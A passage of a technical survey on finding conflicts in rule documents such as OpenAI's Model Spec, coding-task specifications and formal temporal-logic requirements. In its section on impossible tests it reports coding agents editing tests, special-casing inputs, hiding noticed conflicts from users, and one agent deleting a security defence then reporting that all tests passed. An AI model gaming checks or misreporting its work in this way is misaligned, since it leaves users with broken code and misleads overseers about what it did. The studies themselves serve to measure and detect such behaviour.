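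The translation case looks even weaker. The false sentence is the text to be translated, and someone can ask for a translation without believing the text. The developer has also explicitly asked for only the translation. A developer's instruction outranks a user-level default, so the chain of command seems to settle the matter.

The reviewers may have had good answers to these objections, but the objections resemble the earlier question of whether two wheels over the line count as crossing. An engineer who writes a formula has to choose a reading of the rule before the check. With VeriSpec, the language model and then the reviewers make that choice during the check, where it is easier to overlook.

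### Permissions and duties

The reassurance case has a different problem, because one of its rules permits a behavior but doesn't require it. A model that avoids the behavior seems to comply with both rules.

Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, makes the point precise. In its notation, O q means "q is obligatory" and P q means "q is permitted". The standard version defines P q as ¬O¬q, meaning there is no duty to refrain from q. Let r be "the model reassures the mother". On Xie and colleagues' reading, the politeness rule gives P r and the flattery rule gives O¬r. These contradict each other, because P r means that the model has no duty to withhold reassurance and O¬r means that it does. Yet the model can comply with both rules by withholding reassurance.

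The text therefore contradicts itself about what is allowed, but the model can still respond without breaking a rule. Xie and colleagues' definition requires that every response break a rule, so the reassurance case doesn't appear to meet it.

The case may have passed because the method defines a rule's postcondition as something the model must satisfy, while its appendix also counts explicit permissions as rules. If the postcondition of the politeness rule is "the model is polite", then a permission to be polite has become a requirement. This kind of loss led Xie and colleagues to avoid formal translation. Even a duty to be polite wouldn't obviously require flattery, since a model could be kind to the mother without telling her that she did nothing wrong.

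Someone defending the case could reply that the politeness rule grants a "strong" permission, meant as an exception to the rule against flattery. On that reading the model may reassure her but doesn't have to, so a compliant response exists whether or not the permission is strong.

The passage may still need rewriting, because graders have to know whether reassurance is acceptable, and two of them could reasonably disagree. OpenAI may already have dealt with this elsewhere in the document. OpenAI's March 2026 article describes a passage on lying. Under that passage, the model follows norms of politeness but doesn't tell white lies that could amount to sycophancy and go against the user's interest. If the August edition kept that passage, it counts against giving the mother the answer she asks for.

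Without the reassurance case, VeriSpec has four valid reports out of 13, a precision of 30.8%, at a cost of $13.91 each.

Deontic logic also weakens the argument against formalization, since it was designed to keep "may" and "must" apart. The complaint that formalization loses such distinctions applies to LTL and to programs that translate one sentence at a time, but less to formal languages as a whole. However, standard deontic logic doesn't allow duties to conflict, so O q and O ¬q together are a contradiction. The legal case would therefore cause explosion, and an analyst would need a weaker logic to represent it.

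### What VeriSpec could miss

Nobody knows how many conflicts VeriSpec missed in the Model Spec. One way to estimate this would be to plant known conflicts in a document and count how many the tool reports, but Xie and colleagues don't describe such a test. They note that the running total of candidates levels off at the fifth attempt, but that was the last attempt, and a sixth might have found more.

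The design also misses some conflicts. VeriSpec looks for conflicting pairs of rules, but three rules can conflict even when no two of them do. Suppose a model must give either a warning or a referral, must not give warnings, and must not give referrals. It can satisfy any two of these rules but not all three. VeriSpec also compares two rules only if they share a group. The chain of command settles conflicts between levels, but it may settle them badly, for example if a broad root rule overrides a useful default in cases its writers didn't think of.

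The looser method in the comparison used the same groups and produced 221 reports, but only three were valid. The paper describes only five valid conflicts, so these three are presumably among them. If so, VeriSpec's evidence requirement didn't screen out any valid conflicts that the looser method found.

Xie and colleagues accepted no conflicts at the root level, although it contains 190 of the 405 rules. The tie-breaker might explain this, since a model that can fall back on inaction always has an instruction to follow. But inaction can also cause harm, as with the car that waits forever behind a stalled vehicle.

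OpenAI might reduce two of the uncertainties by publishing its own assessment. Xie and colleagues reported all five cases to the developers of the Model Spec, who responded positively and started internal discussions, but this doesn't mean they agreed that each case is a defect. It isn't clear whether OpenAI has since changed any of the five passages. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists no edition later than the one VeriSpec audited. That edition had just clarified how models should handle false premises, the subject of one of the rules in the translation case.

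### Inferring conflicts from models' behaviour

Tests of model specifications usually take the document as given and measure whether models follow it, as *SpecEval* (2025) does for 16 models. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) instead use the models' behaviour to look for faults in the document. They reason that unclear or conflicting rules give models inconsistent training, so models should disagree most where the rules are least clear or conflict most.

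Their method has four steps.

1. Take 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". Have language models write requests that force a choice between the two values in each pair, including versions in which the user clearly favours one side. This gave more than 410,000 scenarios.
2. Collect answers from twelve models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI.
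3. For each scenario, have Claude 4 Opus write a scale for each value, from 0 (the answer strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and place all the answers on it.
4. Calculate the standard deviation of the scores for each value, and use the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement. A scenario counts as high-disagreement at 1.5 or above, which two models reach if one scores 6 and the other 3.

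One example is a request for a paragraph that promises a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs.

To link disagreement to OpenAI's document, Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether the answers from the five OpenAI models complied with it. They flagged an answer if a majority of the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row covers 1,000 scenarios.

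| Scenarios | No answer flagged | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most because it may reveal faults in the rules themselves. If the rules are clear and compatible and five models respond in very different ways, at least one response should be acceptable. In one scenario where none was, Zhang and colleagues found that answering would break the safety rules, while refusing would break the rule to assume good intentions, because the user might be doing legitimate research.

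This is a reasonable inference, but hard questions could produce the same pattern, because models may disagree more and make more mistakes on them even when the rules are clear. Disagreement alone is also a weak sign of a conflict, since at least one answer passed in about 95% of the scenarios that divided the OpenAI models. It is more useful for deciding which scenarios to examine.

Xie and colleagues raise two further objections. OpenAI doesn't disclose which edition of the Model Spec it used to train each model, so disagreement may reflect differences in training. A conflict that every model resolves in the same way produces no disagreement. Zhang and colleagues' results include a possible example, in which all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges flagged the refusals because the Model Spec requires models to present perspectives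 from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues see a clash with the rules on factual accuracy, but the models may have broken a clear rule. Distinguishing these explanations requires rereading the Model Spec as well as observing the models' behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues claim to have found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities, while VeriSpec found five. The counts are hard to compare because Zhang and colleagues count scenarios, while VeriSpec counts each conflict between rules once. One pair of badly written rules can cause problems in hundreds of scenarios. The two teams also used different editions of the document.

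Both methods rely on language models to interpret the rules, and Zhang and colleagues measured how far such interpretations differ. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a model had written a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request. o3 rated the answer compliant because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet flagged the omission as a violation of the rule on factual accuracy.

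These differences greatly affect the results. Among the scenarios that divided the OpenAI models most, majority vote flagged all five answers in 9.7% of cases. When an objection from any one judge was enough, the figure was 49.4%.

VeriSpec could have the same weakness, because a single model decides which conflicts the reviewers see. Xie and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra produced similar findings to Claude Opus 5, which is encouraging, but they give no figures for the overlap. They also don't report testing a range of models on their five witness situations, which would take little effort. If models gave different answers to "Tell me I'm not a bad mom", and judges disagreed about which answers complied, OpenAI would have a better reason to rewrite the passage than the audit alone provides.

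## Does the formal version say what the requirement meant?

An engineer who formalizes "never cross the line" as a ban on putting even one wheel over it may validly prove a conflict that isn't in the traffic code.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties of a faithful translation. A formal statement is complete if it allows every behaviour the author intended, and sound if it allows nothing else. A proof of conflict needs only completeness. If two formal rules are complete and no behaviour satisfies both, then no behaviour satisfies both originals. Formal rules that are too loose can therefore hide a conflict, but only rules that are too strict, like the ban on a single wheel, can create one.

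Xie and colleagues keep rules in English because they think translating them into a formal language loses too much meaning. This loss is easiest to measure in software, where researchers can insert a conflict deliberately and so know the right answer.

### Coding tasks with impossible tests

A coding agent usually gets a written description of a bug or feature and a set of tests that the finished code should pass. If a test contradicts the description, no code can satisfy both. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, created such tasks to see what agents do. They started from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A language model then altered the tests in one of two ways:

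- A *one-off* change replaces one expected value, so a test that expected f(2) to be 4 now expects 5.
- A *conflicting* change adds a test that expects 5 and keeps the one that expects 4.

The prompt instructed the agents to stop and report any flawed test, and not to write code around it. An agent that passes the altered tests has violated the description. GPT-5 passed them in 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but in only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognized the test's input, or that counted its own calls and gave a different answer the second time. When agents could end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

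The SWE-bench figures need some caution because some of the altered tasks are impossible for reasons unrelated to the description. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excludes 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the alteration broke the test file, for example by stopping it from compiling.

Some newer models still exploit such tests. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) used 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. GPT-5.6 Sol violated the specification in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%, while two Claude models never violated it. The three models that violated it had nearly always noted the conflict in their reasoning, but they explained it clearly to the user in only 27% of those runs. The study is small, and its rates may not hold for other tasks.

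The harm can extend to security. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) shows a patch in which an agent deleted a security defence to satisfy an altered test, although its instructions were to preserve it. The agent then reported that all tests passed.

### From a bug report to a theorem

SpecGuard, Biyani and Dvijotham's tool, looks for the conflict before a coding agent starts work. It divides the job among three language-model agents.

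1. The SpecAgent reads the description and the code, but not the tests. It writes a Lean function, Spec.run, that computes the intended output for any input.
2. The TestAgent translates each test into Lean, recording the scenario and the result the test demands. Its instructions forbid it to repair or judge the tests.
3. The Certifier writes a connector, a function that turns each test scenario into an input for Spec.run and compares the output with the demanded result. If Spec.run can't represent the scenario, the connector should return "none".

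The SpecAgent doesn't see the tests because it might copy an error from them into the specification.

In one task, Django, a framework for building websites, should print every year with four digits, but the altered test expects "001" for the year 1. The SpecAgent wrote a function that adds leading zeros to a year until it has four digits. The connector passes it the year 1, and Lean computes "0001", which doesn't match the test.

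Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every Lean proof, then checks a theorem with two parts: the connector could represent every test, and Spec.run fails at least one of them. Biyani and Dvijotham state their goal more broadly. With D for the formal description and T for the formal tests, it is

¬∃f: D(f) ∧ T(f),

which means that no program f satisfies both. This follows from the theorem only if satisfying the description means giving the same outputs as Spec.run. For four-digit years that is reasonable, because the description allows only one answer.

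Many descriptions allow several correct outputs. Suppose a description calls for a function that plans any legal route past a stalled car, and the routes over the line and along the pavement are both legal. Spec.run has to return one of them, say the route over the line, so the specification is sound but incomplete. If a test expects the pavement route, Lean will certify a conflict, but the conflict is spurious because a program that returns that route satisfies both the description and the test.

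A safer design would have the SpecAgent write a condition defining the acceptable outputs for each input. A certificate would then have to show that no acceptable output passes the test. That is harder to prove in general, because running a single function is no longer enough.

Lean can also accept a certificate whose proof doesn't depend on the test. In a task about the plotting library matplotlib, the altered test requires an error that the description doesn't call for. The SpecAgent's outputs didn't include "raises an error", so the Certifier wrote a connector that always reports a failed test. The verdict was right, but Lean would have accepted the same proof whatever the test required. A simple check would be to replace the required result with Spec.run's own output. If the connector still reports a failure, the proof doesn't depend on the test.

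### How strong is the evidence for a conflict?

Biyani and Dvijotham distinguish five levels of evidence. The last column adds what an engineer still has to trust at each level.

| Level | Evidence | What remains to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Model judgment | A model's verdict that the description and tests conflict | The model |
| Execution checked | A run in which an executable specification disagrees with a test | The specification, the reading of the test, and the software that ran them |
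| Property tested | Many generated inputs or counterexamples | The same, over a wider range of inputs |
| Formally certified | A theorem that Lean's kernel has checked | The formal description, formal tests and connector |
| Human verified | A certificate, plus a person's comparison of the formal statements with the originals | The person's reading |

In SpecGuard, the step from execution to certification is small, because Lean proves the theorem by computing the output of Spec.run, much as an ordinary program would. Biyani and Dvijotham also built a version that writes the specification in Python and runs it. Given both the original and the altered tests, the Python version detected 74.8% of conflicts and the Lean version 73.9%. Anyone can recheck the Lean certificate without trusting the people or models that produced it. But the certificate doesn't make the translation more faithful, so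 the step to human verification matters more.

### Results on 349 altered tasks

The main experiment used 349 SWE-bench tasks with one-off changes and measured the false positive rate on the same tasks with their original tests. For comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol inspected each repository and judged directly whether the tests conflicted with the description. Its verdict was the majority of five judgments. All figures are percentages, and "detected" includes certified conflicts and those supported only by execution.

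| Method and model | Detected | Certified | Missed | Inconclusive | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8 | 49.6 | 6.6 | 20.6 | 4.0 |
| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5 | 47.0 | 4.3 | 25.2 | 3.4 |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5 | 47.9 | 8.6 | 33.0 | 12.0 |
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 51.1 | 8.1 | 34.9 | 6.0 |
| Model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2 | – | 39.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

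SpecGuard missed far fewer conflicts than the judge (8.1% against 39.8%), even though it detected slightly fewer with the same model. It missed fewer because it usually returned "inconclusive" where the judge cleared the task, which only helps if someone acts on the inconclusive results. An engineer who holds back the inconclusive tasks as well as the detected conflicts would stop about 92% of the conflicted tasks, along with roughly 24% of the unaltered ones.

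False positives matter more when conflicts are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks contain a conflict. At the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard would give about 29 correct conflict verdicts and 57 false ones, so most of its conflict verdicts would be wrong. The judge would give about 30 correct and 22 false. An engineer might still prefer SpecGuard, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to deal with, while a missed conflict could mean losing a security defence.

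Some certificates also concern behaviour that the bug report doesn't mention. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test checks something the report leaves open. For example, one report is about stacking empty matrices, while the altered test concerns matrix multiplication. SpecGuard correctly returned "inconclusive" in this case, because the specification covered only the shapes of stacked matrices. Across all 51 tasks, though, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a certificate in 32.0% of runs. These make up about one in eleven of the model's certificates. The benchmark counts them as successes because the test was altered, but the test can't contradict a report that doesn't cover the behaviour being tested.

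Biyani and Dvijotham also tested SpecGuard on 22 conflicts that developers had reported on GitHub in 2026. It found nine, eight of them with certificates, missed one and returned "inconclusive" for twelve. This is encouraging because nobody had selected the cases for being easy to formalize. However, all 22 were real conflicts, so the test could not measure false alarms. The task descriptions also came from the record of what the developers had intended, so they may have been clearer than those an agent would normally receive.

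### Where the translation goes wrong

An annotator experienced in Lean audited 60 certificates, 15 from each model, and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. The 52 included all 30 from the two Claude models. The sample came from altered tasks on which SpecGuard had correctly reported a conflict, so its answer was right even when the certificate was spurious. On an unaltered task, the same kind of mistake could produce a false positive.

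In a separate audit of 99 wrong verdicts, 69% of the errors arose in the connector, 20% in the specification and 8% in the transcription of the tests. None arose in Lean's proof checking. Two agents can each translate their own text well and still choose incompatible representations, and the Certifier then has to guess how one maps onto the other.

Error rates also varied by type of task. GPT-5.6 Sol's verdict was wrong in 27.4% of runs when the answer depended on data prepared for the test. When the answer depended on a heavy algorithm, the verdict was wrong in only 2.2% of runs but inconclusive in 68.9%. Missing context seems more dangerous than difficult computation, because the agents fill it in instead of returning an inconclusive verdict.

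When the TestAgent has both the original and the altered test, detection rises by 17 to 25 percentage points, to 89.4% for Claude Fable 5. Engineers have both versions whenever someone edits an existing test, so SpecGuard may be most useful for reviewing such edits.

For small, self-contained problems, the specifications are usually good. On 187 competition-style tasks with human-written specifications, Lean proved that 180 of SpecGuard's specifications were equivalent to the human ones.

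### Describing the formula without seeing the requirement

Lean can't find errors of meaning, so someone or something else has to compare the formal statement with the original. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *claimcheck* that the obvious method, showing a model both and asking whether they match, lets the requirement bias the model. Suppose the requirement is to sort a list, but the specification only says that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that specification. A model that has just read "sort a list" may assume the specification also requires the output to contain the same elements as the input.

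In claimcheck, one model describes the formal statement in English without seeing the requirement. A second model, which doesn't see the formal statement, compares this description with the requirement. For the sorting example, the description should mention only increasing order, which makes the missing condition easier to notice.

Amster and colleagues tested this on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages. Most such benchmarks create incorrect pairs by altering correct ones, so a judge can score well just by noticing edits. To prevent this, they rewrote the formal statement in about a third of the pairs without changing its meaning. A judge's score is the average of the percentage of faithful statements it accepts and the percentage of unfaithful ones it rejects.

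| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Claimcheck improves on the simple judge by 8.2 to 9.8 points and on the judge with the list by 4.2 to 6.0 points. The second comparison is fairer because claimcheck uses that list too.

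Most of the improvement comes from accepting more faithful statements, but a user of SpecGuard has a greater need to reject unfaithful ones. In Lean, the language SpecGuard uses, the judge with the list rejected 95.9% of unfaithful statements, while claimcheck rejected 88.4%. An engineer who screened conflict certificates with claimcheck rather than the judge would therefore let through nearly three times as many bad translations, though they would discard fewer good ones.

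The benefit may also fade as models improve. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge tested, scored between 91.4 and 94.8 with a single simple prompt. A variant of claimcheck that also shows the judge the formal statement scored within a point of Gemini's result with the list alone.

Models repeat their mistakes, so asking one for many translations and taking the most common isn't a reliable alternative. Dai and colleagues describe a task that asks for the last position at which a list decreases, or −1 if it never does. Of 30 translations by one model, 8 shared an error that allowed −1 for every list, and only 5 were correct. Their method has the model translate the requirement into two formal languages in which the same statement has different structures. It accepts a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent.

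On LiveCodeBench, 50% to 64% of the specifications accepted this way were correct, depending on the model, compared with 26% to 58% for voting. So even when two differently structured translations agree, they are often both wrong. The method also accepted a specification for only 8.8% of the tasks, compared with 48.8% for voting.

Sometimes a formal statement is faithful to one reasonable reading of its source and unfaithful to another. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) adds the label "not decidable" for such cases. For example, a formula that bans even a single wheel over the line would get this label if the traffic code bans crossing the line but doesn't define "cross".

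### What this means for each view

The spurious certificates are another reason for engineers who remove contradictions before verification to first check that the contradictions exist in the original text.

Merged models with many truth values could have errors like those in SpecGuard's connector. The signature map in XBel does a similar job, so a result of TF might reflect a bad match rather than a disagreement between the city and the county. Paraconsistent logics limit the damage from a mistranslated rule, but they still assign the value "both" to a contradiction that the translator introduced.

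The results are better for ranking. When Ozer and Nti added a short instruction to put the specification first, leave a contradictory test failing and explain why, none of the seven models they tested violated the specification in 280 runs. Writing such an instruction takes far less work than producing a certificate. But it may not be enough for larger tasks, since GPT-5 had a similar instruction in ImpossibleBench and still exploited more than half of the altered SWE-bench tasks. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it isn't clear which explains the gap. SpecGuard itself assumes a ranking, since it treats the description as authoritative and the tests as possibly wrong. The certificate proves that the two disagree but can't show which should change.

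Treating specifications as uncertain has the most support. SpecGuard's "inconclusive" verdict plays a similar role to the value "unknown", and it accounts for most of the tool's advantage over the judge. The SpecAgent could go further and write a specification for each plausible reading of the description. SpecGuard would then certify a conflict only if the tests failed under every reading. This might have prevented some of the spurious certificates, though it wouldn't help if every reading shared the same mistake.

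Auditing in English avoids the connector, but the auditor still has to interpret the rules. The judge's 39.8% miss rate is a reason for caution, although it doesn't apply directly to VeriSpec, which looks for conflicts within a single document and has stricter rules of evidence. SpecGuard's success doesn't transfer easily to documents like the Model Spec, because a test that requires "001" is much easier to formalize than a rule that a model "may" be polite.

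### An experiment to compare formalizing with auditing in English

No study described here compares the two approaches on the same rules. A good test would use a document full of exceptions and permissions, such as a traffic code or the Model Spec. The experimenters would insert conflicts between two rules, conflicts that arise only when three rules are combined, and conflicts that depend on timing or quantities. They would also insert apparent conflicts that an exception elsewhere in the document resolves.

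One team would audit the document in English and supply the evidence that VeriSpec requires. The other would formalize it in a language that can express permissions, use a solver to find conflicts, and turn each one into a concrete situation. Both would use the same language model and budget. Reviewers who didn't know which team had produced a situation would decide whether any behaviour in that situation could comply with all the rules. The experimenters would count the conflicts found, the false reports and the hours of review.

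The false conflicts would test Xie and colleagues' objection most directly. If the formalizing team reported many of them and the English team didn't, translation would have lost the exceptions, as the objection predicts. If the formalizing team made no more false reports than the English team and found three-rule or timing conflicts that the English team missed, the objection would fail for that kind of document. The experimenters should also include rules with unplanted conflicts, because planted ones may be unusually easy to formalize.

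## How much computation the checks need

Even a faithful specification may take too long to check. If the system is already a finite transition system, tolerating a conflict by using more truth values or a second negation usually adds little computation to an ordinary check. Finding out whether any controller could satisfy the rules, or choosing which rules to give up, takes far more computation.

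### State explosion

The stalled-car model has three states. Engineers usually describe larger systems with variables, and each combination of values is a possible state. Thirty yes-or-no variables give 2³⁰ combinations, about 1.07 billion, and each additional one doubles the number. Researchers call this growth "state explosion".

The amount of computation matters for all the formal views, but a many-valued model can be smaller than an ordinary one. Chechik and colleagues point out that ordinary checkers typically handle an unknown fact by copying the state once for each value the fact might have, so a state with ten unknown facts becomes 1,024 states. With a third truth value it remains a single state, which an engineer checks twice, once under pessimistic assumptions about the unknown facts and once under optimistic ones. Merging descriptions needn't add many states either. In the thermostat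 example, the heater and the air conditioner have four states each, and the merged model has five because they share three.

The advantage disappears if a program generates the model by listing every combination of values. If each of 30 facts can be true, false, both or neither, there are 4³⁰ combinations, which is more than a billion billion.

### What ordinary checks cost

A CTL check takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. The checker starts with the shortest parts of the formula and marks the states where each part holds. Each part takes about one pass over the model's states and transitions, so a model with a billion states is slow to check.

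An LTL check also takes time proportional to the size of the model, but in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the length of the formula. This is because the automaton that detects violations may have to store a lot of information about the past. Suppose a delivery van may enter any of 20 restricted zones, as long as it never enters all of them. The automaton has to track which zones the van has already entered, so it needs at least 2²⁰ (1,048,576) states. Most rules are much simpler, and "never cross" needs only two states.

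LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the input and is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved this way. The checker needs so little memory because it can compute the automaton's states as it goes instead of storing them all. Every known algorithm still takes exponential time in the worst case. LTL satisfiability is also PSPACE-complete, since the checker searches the same kind of automaton, but without a model.

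Realizability is harder to check. Deciding whether a controller exists for a formula of length n can take time on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion for n = 5 and a 309-digit number for n = 10. The first exponential comes from the automaton, as before. The second arises because the automaton can guess how a run will continue and succeeds if any guess is right, but a controller has to act before the future traffic is known. The algorithm therefore has to track all the guesses at once, and an automaton with 2ⁿ states has 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets of states.

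GR(1) avoids doubly exponential time by restricting what engineers can write, mainly to conditions on the starting state, on single steps, and on things that happen again and again. A standard algorithm takes time proportional to at most the cube of the number of states. Ten yes-or-no variables give about a thousand states, and the cube of that is about a billion. For 30 variables the cube is about 10²⁷, so the restriction doesn't prevent state explosion.

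### Ten parties, ten checks

Many-valued checking adds little to this computation. Bruns and Godefroid prove that the computation it needs grows linearly with the number of join-irreducible elements. Their reduction uses one ordinary check for each of these truth values. The computation grows with the model and the formula as it does in an ordinary check. Li and colleagues give the same limit of one ordinary check per join-irreducible element for rules requiring a condition to always hold.

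Suppose ten parties each judge every fact true or false. Their answers can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and each combination is a truth value. Ten ordinary checks are enough, because only the ten values in which exactly one party says "true" are join-irreducible. If the parties may also answer "don't know", there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 truth values but only 20 checks, two for each party. One treats "don't know" as false, and the other treats it as true.

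The number of checks grows even more slowly when the join-irreducible elements form a chain, so that any two values can be ranked. A confidence scale with 1,024 levels, for example, has 1,023 join-irreducible elements. A formula that reaches one level also reaches every lower level, so the checker can start in the middle and halve the remaining range with each check. The number of checks is therefore logarithmic in the number of levels, and ten are again enough. No method based on yes-or-no checks could guarantee fewer, because nine answers can distinguish only 512 results.

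A scale with infinitely many levels, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1, causes no difficulty either. Bruns and Godefroid note that a finite model with finitely many facts uses only finitely many of the levels. The stalled-car model has three facts in three states, so it uses at most nine levels of confidence, plus at most nine more for the negated facts. The result of a check is one of these 18 levels, and five ordinary checks can find it.

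Handling ten parties takes little computation because each has a complete view of the model, and the checker can evaluate each view separately. Ten independent questions about what the rules mean take much more, because their answers can occur in any combination and each combination needs its own check.

The linear growth also holds for questions about what groups can achieve, such as whether two drones can guarantee that they visit every polluted area. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* shows that checking such properties in the logic ATL\* is complete for doubly exponential time, as it is with two truth values. In the simpler logic ATL, checking takes polynomial time. The paper also reports that extra truth values add no significant computation in practice. In its drone example, some of the experts' models turn out to be identical, so a checker could skip a few checks.

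Checks in the paraconsistent logics of Kamide and Endo need about as little computation. Translating a formula into ordinary temporal logic replaces each negated operator with one or two others, so the formula grows by at most a small constant factor. The analyst runs only two checks.

### When the reduction needs changes

Bruns and Godefroid's bound requires a finite, distributive lattice with a De Morgan negation, and moves that either exist or don't. It also assumes that formulas only combine truth values and never compare them.

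The logic in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* does compare truth values. Its version of "if a then b" is true when a ≤ b and false otherwise. Suppose the confidence that an oncoming car is near is 0.7, and the confidence that the driverless car gives way is 0.6. The rule "if an oncoming car is near, the driverless car gives way" is then false. The reduction begins with the strictest expert, who counts only complete confidence as true. This expert rejects both statements, so the conditional is trivially true for this expert. The procedure would then assume, without checking, that every less strict expert agrees, and report that the rule is true.

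The paper proves that no reduction to two truth values can avoid such errors for every formula with comparisons if the reduction does not depend on the particular model. Its solution is to calculate and compare the values of both sides in every state, record the result as a new fact, and continue with the rest of the formula. The number of ordinary checks remains proportional to the length of the formula and the number of truth values. The main drawback is that the checker needs values for every state, even if the engineer only cares about the initial one.

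Many-valued moves require a different change. Suppose the move from s0 to s1 has the value "maybe". A pessimist should ignore the move when checking whether the car can arrive, because it may not exist, but include it when checking whether the car always stays in its lane, because it may exist. Chechik and colleagues' definitions of the "next step" operators imply that each expert needs two sets of moves, one for "on some path" and one for "on every path". The number of checks stays the same, but an ordinary checker needs some modification. For two parties whose middle values are each other's negation, each party's two sets are identical and contain the moves it believes in.

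*Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* takes a simpler approach. The engineer decides which weights are strong enough, deletes the moves with weaker weights, and runs the check as before. This adds almost no computation, but the answer depends on the engineer's choice. If pulling out has a weight of 0.7, the car can arrive with a threshold of 0.6 but not with 0.8.

### Decision diagrams

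Checkers can often avoid listing states one by one. A binary decision diagram represents a set of states as a flowchart that tests one variable at a time and stores repeated parts only once. For example, 30 variables have 536,870,912 states in which an even number of them are true, but the diagram for that set needs only 59 tests, because all that matters at each step is whether the count so far is odd or even. Other sets have no small diagram, so the worst case doesn't improve.

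XChek, a checker by Chechik and colleagues, applies this idea directly to many-valued models. Its diagrams allow variables with more than two values, and for each formula it sorts the states into one set per truth value. To calculate "on every path" and "on some path", it uses precomputed tables that list, for each truth value, every set of values whose "and" or "or" produces it. There are 16 sets to consider in a logic with four values but 2¹⁰²⁴ in one with 1,024 values, so the tables are practical only for small logics. The later method of Chechik, Devereux and colleagues avoids this problem.

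The description of XChek dates from about 2001 and is mainly of historical interest. It gives no running times because the program wasn't finished. Bruns and Godefroid report no measurements either, so the argument that tolerating inconsistency takes little computation rests more on theorems than on measured running times.

Bruns and Godefroid also describe a direct method, in which an automaton can pass truth values besides "true" and "false" from state to state. For CTL formulas it takes linear time. The direct method can stop early when a question is easy. If ten parties disagree about whether the car may cross in the initial state, the direct method reads the answer from that state, while the reduction runs ten small checks. But the reduction works with existing model checkers and benefits whenever they improve, which probably matters more to an engineer.

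### Choosing which rules to keep

When rules conflict, finding the best subset that some controller can satisfy can take a lot of computation. An engineer may have to run a realizability check on a large share of the subsets, and a set of 20 rules has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them.

Finding one minimal core, a set of conflicting rules that stops conflicting if any rule is removed, takes only 20 checks by deletion filtering. Finding the smallest core is harder because there may be many minimal cores. Suppose a robot has 20 errands and enough battery for any nine of them. Every set of ten errands is a minimal core, which makes 184,756 cores. These are all the same size, but in general, finding one core doesn't show whether a smaller one exists. Even for formulas without temporal operators, finding a smallest core or a largest satisfiable set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time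 in the worst case.

An engineer can also find an achievable set quickly by going through the rules in any order and keeping each one that a controller can satisfy together with those already kept. After 20 checks, no other rule can be added, but a different order might have kept more. In the earlier example with the yellow line, an engineer who starts with "eventually arrive" has to drop both traffic rules, while one who starts with the traffic rules keeps both and drops "eventually arrive".

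The quick method is exact under a strict ranking, where each rule outweighs all the rules below it together, provided that each rule either holds or fails, without degrees of violation. The engineer checks the rules from most to least important, and the set that remains after 20 checks is the best one. Ranking the rules therefore saves much computation as well as settling priorities. If the engineer leaves many rules unranked or uses weights, the longer search may be needed again.

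A search may still be needed when parties disagree. For ten parties, ten checks on a merged model show which of them could get a controller they accept, but each may need a different controller. One more check, with all their requirements joined by "and", shows whether a single controller could satisfy everyone. If it can't, finding the largest group that one controller could satisfy may mean searching through 1,024 groups. Corea and colleagues' measures of inconsistency also involve a search, for the assignment with the fewest contradictory values.

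### Maximum realizability

Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2019), in *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a MaxSAT solver for this search. Such a solver looks for values of yes-or-no variables that satisfy as many of the given conditions as possible. In the version they use, all hard conditions must hold, and the solver maximises the total weight of the soft conditions that hold.

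The engineer likewise divides the rules into hard and soft ones. In the basic method, a soft rule has the form "always φ", and a controller can satisfy it to one of four degrees:

- φ always holds (G φ)
- φ always holds from some point on (FG φ)
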